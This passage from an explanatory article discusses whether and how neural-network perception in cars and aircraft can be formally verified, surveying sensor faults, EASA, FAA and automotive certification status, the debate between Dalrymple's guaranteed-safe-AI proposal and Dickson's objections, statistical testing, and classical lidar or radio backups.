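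Sensor faults can make a vehicle unsafe even when the proof about its network still holds. If the camera freezes, it keeps sending the same clear image. Every per-image certificate remains valid, but after one second the car is 20 metres closer to the obstacle than the image shows. A time stamp on each image would reveal this fault. Dirt on the lens is harder to handle because it hides the same part of every image and so causes long runs of errors. A bent camera mount violates the assumption that the camera is calibrated.

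### What regulators ask for

No major aviation authority requires a formal proof for a neural network, and most of the detailed rules are still drafts. Aviation grades components by the harm their failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor), and has a further level for no safety effect. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept learned components only below level B. A camera that guides an aircraft to touchdown on its own would normally be level A or B.

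In its guidance, EASA asks developers for measured performance, robustness, limits on the error for new data, and evidence that installing the model hasn't degraded it. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a new draft of the guidance that also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

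In aviation, the DO-333 standard already allows formal proofs to replace some tests of conventional software. For neural networks, Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal methods are among the techniques "being explored as acceptable means of compliance". EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that such methods can help meet several of EASA's objectives. Its demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, which is a much easier case than a network that processes camera images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators have still not issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

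The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model more than about the development process, including how much the model's output changes when its input does. Lipschitz bounds and verifiers measure this, so a proof might fit the American approach quite well.

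Both authorities are involved in a joint standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, whose first version covers only levels C and D. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

The specification ISO/PAS 8800 has offered guidance for road vehicles since December 2024. Manufacturers who follow it provide a structured safety argument rather than a proof of the network, and it isn't binding by itself. The United Nations body for vehicle rules is working on a reference document about AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on AI-09-06 (consolidated reference document)* (2026) records that France supports keeping unreliable uncertainty estimates and adversarial inputs on the reference document's list of risks.

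Camera-based emergency braking is already common in cars and is approved based on track tests such as those in UN Regulation 152. Aviation seems to have no equivalent yet. The landing camera in EASA's 2024 guidance is an example for developers, not an approved product (AIN, *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper*, 2024). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025, but EASA (2026) mentioned none in its September overview.

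### Whether to prove the network at all

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems should come with a model of the world, a formal safety requirement and a verifier that proves the requirement holds in that model. The braking study has this structure. Its world model consists of the learned camera and the formulas for distance and speed, and the requirement is to stop before the obstacle.

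Andrew Dickson replied the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A strong guarantee would need an accurate model of that world and precise measurements of its current state, and Dickson doubts that either is available for the threats that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model. A runway is much easier to model than most of the threats in this debate, because its shape and markings are known. But nobody has proved how far a real camera image can differ from the modelled one, so Dickson's objection still applies.

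Valentin and colleagues prefer statistical evidence and run-time monitoring for landing. They write that formal methods often need strong assumptions and scale poorly to complex problems. Before deployment, they would search simulations for failures and estimate how likely these are. This approach was important in the safety case for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. In flight, their integrity check would reject suspicious estimates. These methods work with full-size networks, but confirming very low failure rates would take millions of test landings. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford co-authored both this work and the braking proof.

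Ayoosh Bansal and colleagues would keep neural networks out of the most critical task, detecting obstacles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) analyses a classical lidar algorithm that involves no learning and derives strict limits on what it can detect. Such limits can be derived from geometry. For example, if a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart, they are about 28 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so at least three of them hit any solid obstacle 1 metre high. The network can still classify objects and plan the route, while the lidar system brakes for obstacles the network has missed.

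This seems the most practical option for cars, but the two systems must not fail together. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, the rate rises to about one in 10,000. The backup can also brake for harmless objects, which is dangerous in fast traffic.

An obstacle detector can't serve as the backup for landing, because a runway is flat and the aircraft has to find it rather than avoid it. The backup would have to be another source of position, such as radio landing equipment or satellite navigation. Li and colleagues note that camera landing systems are of interest for airports without the expensive radio equipment, so the airports where the camera would be most useful lack one of the best backups.
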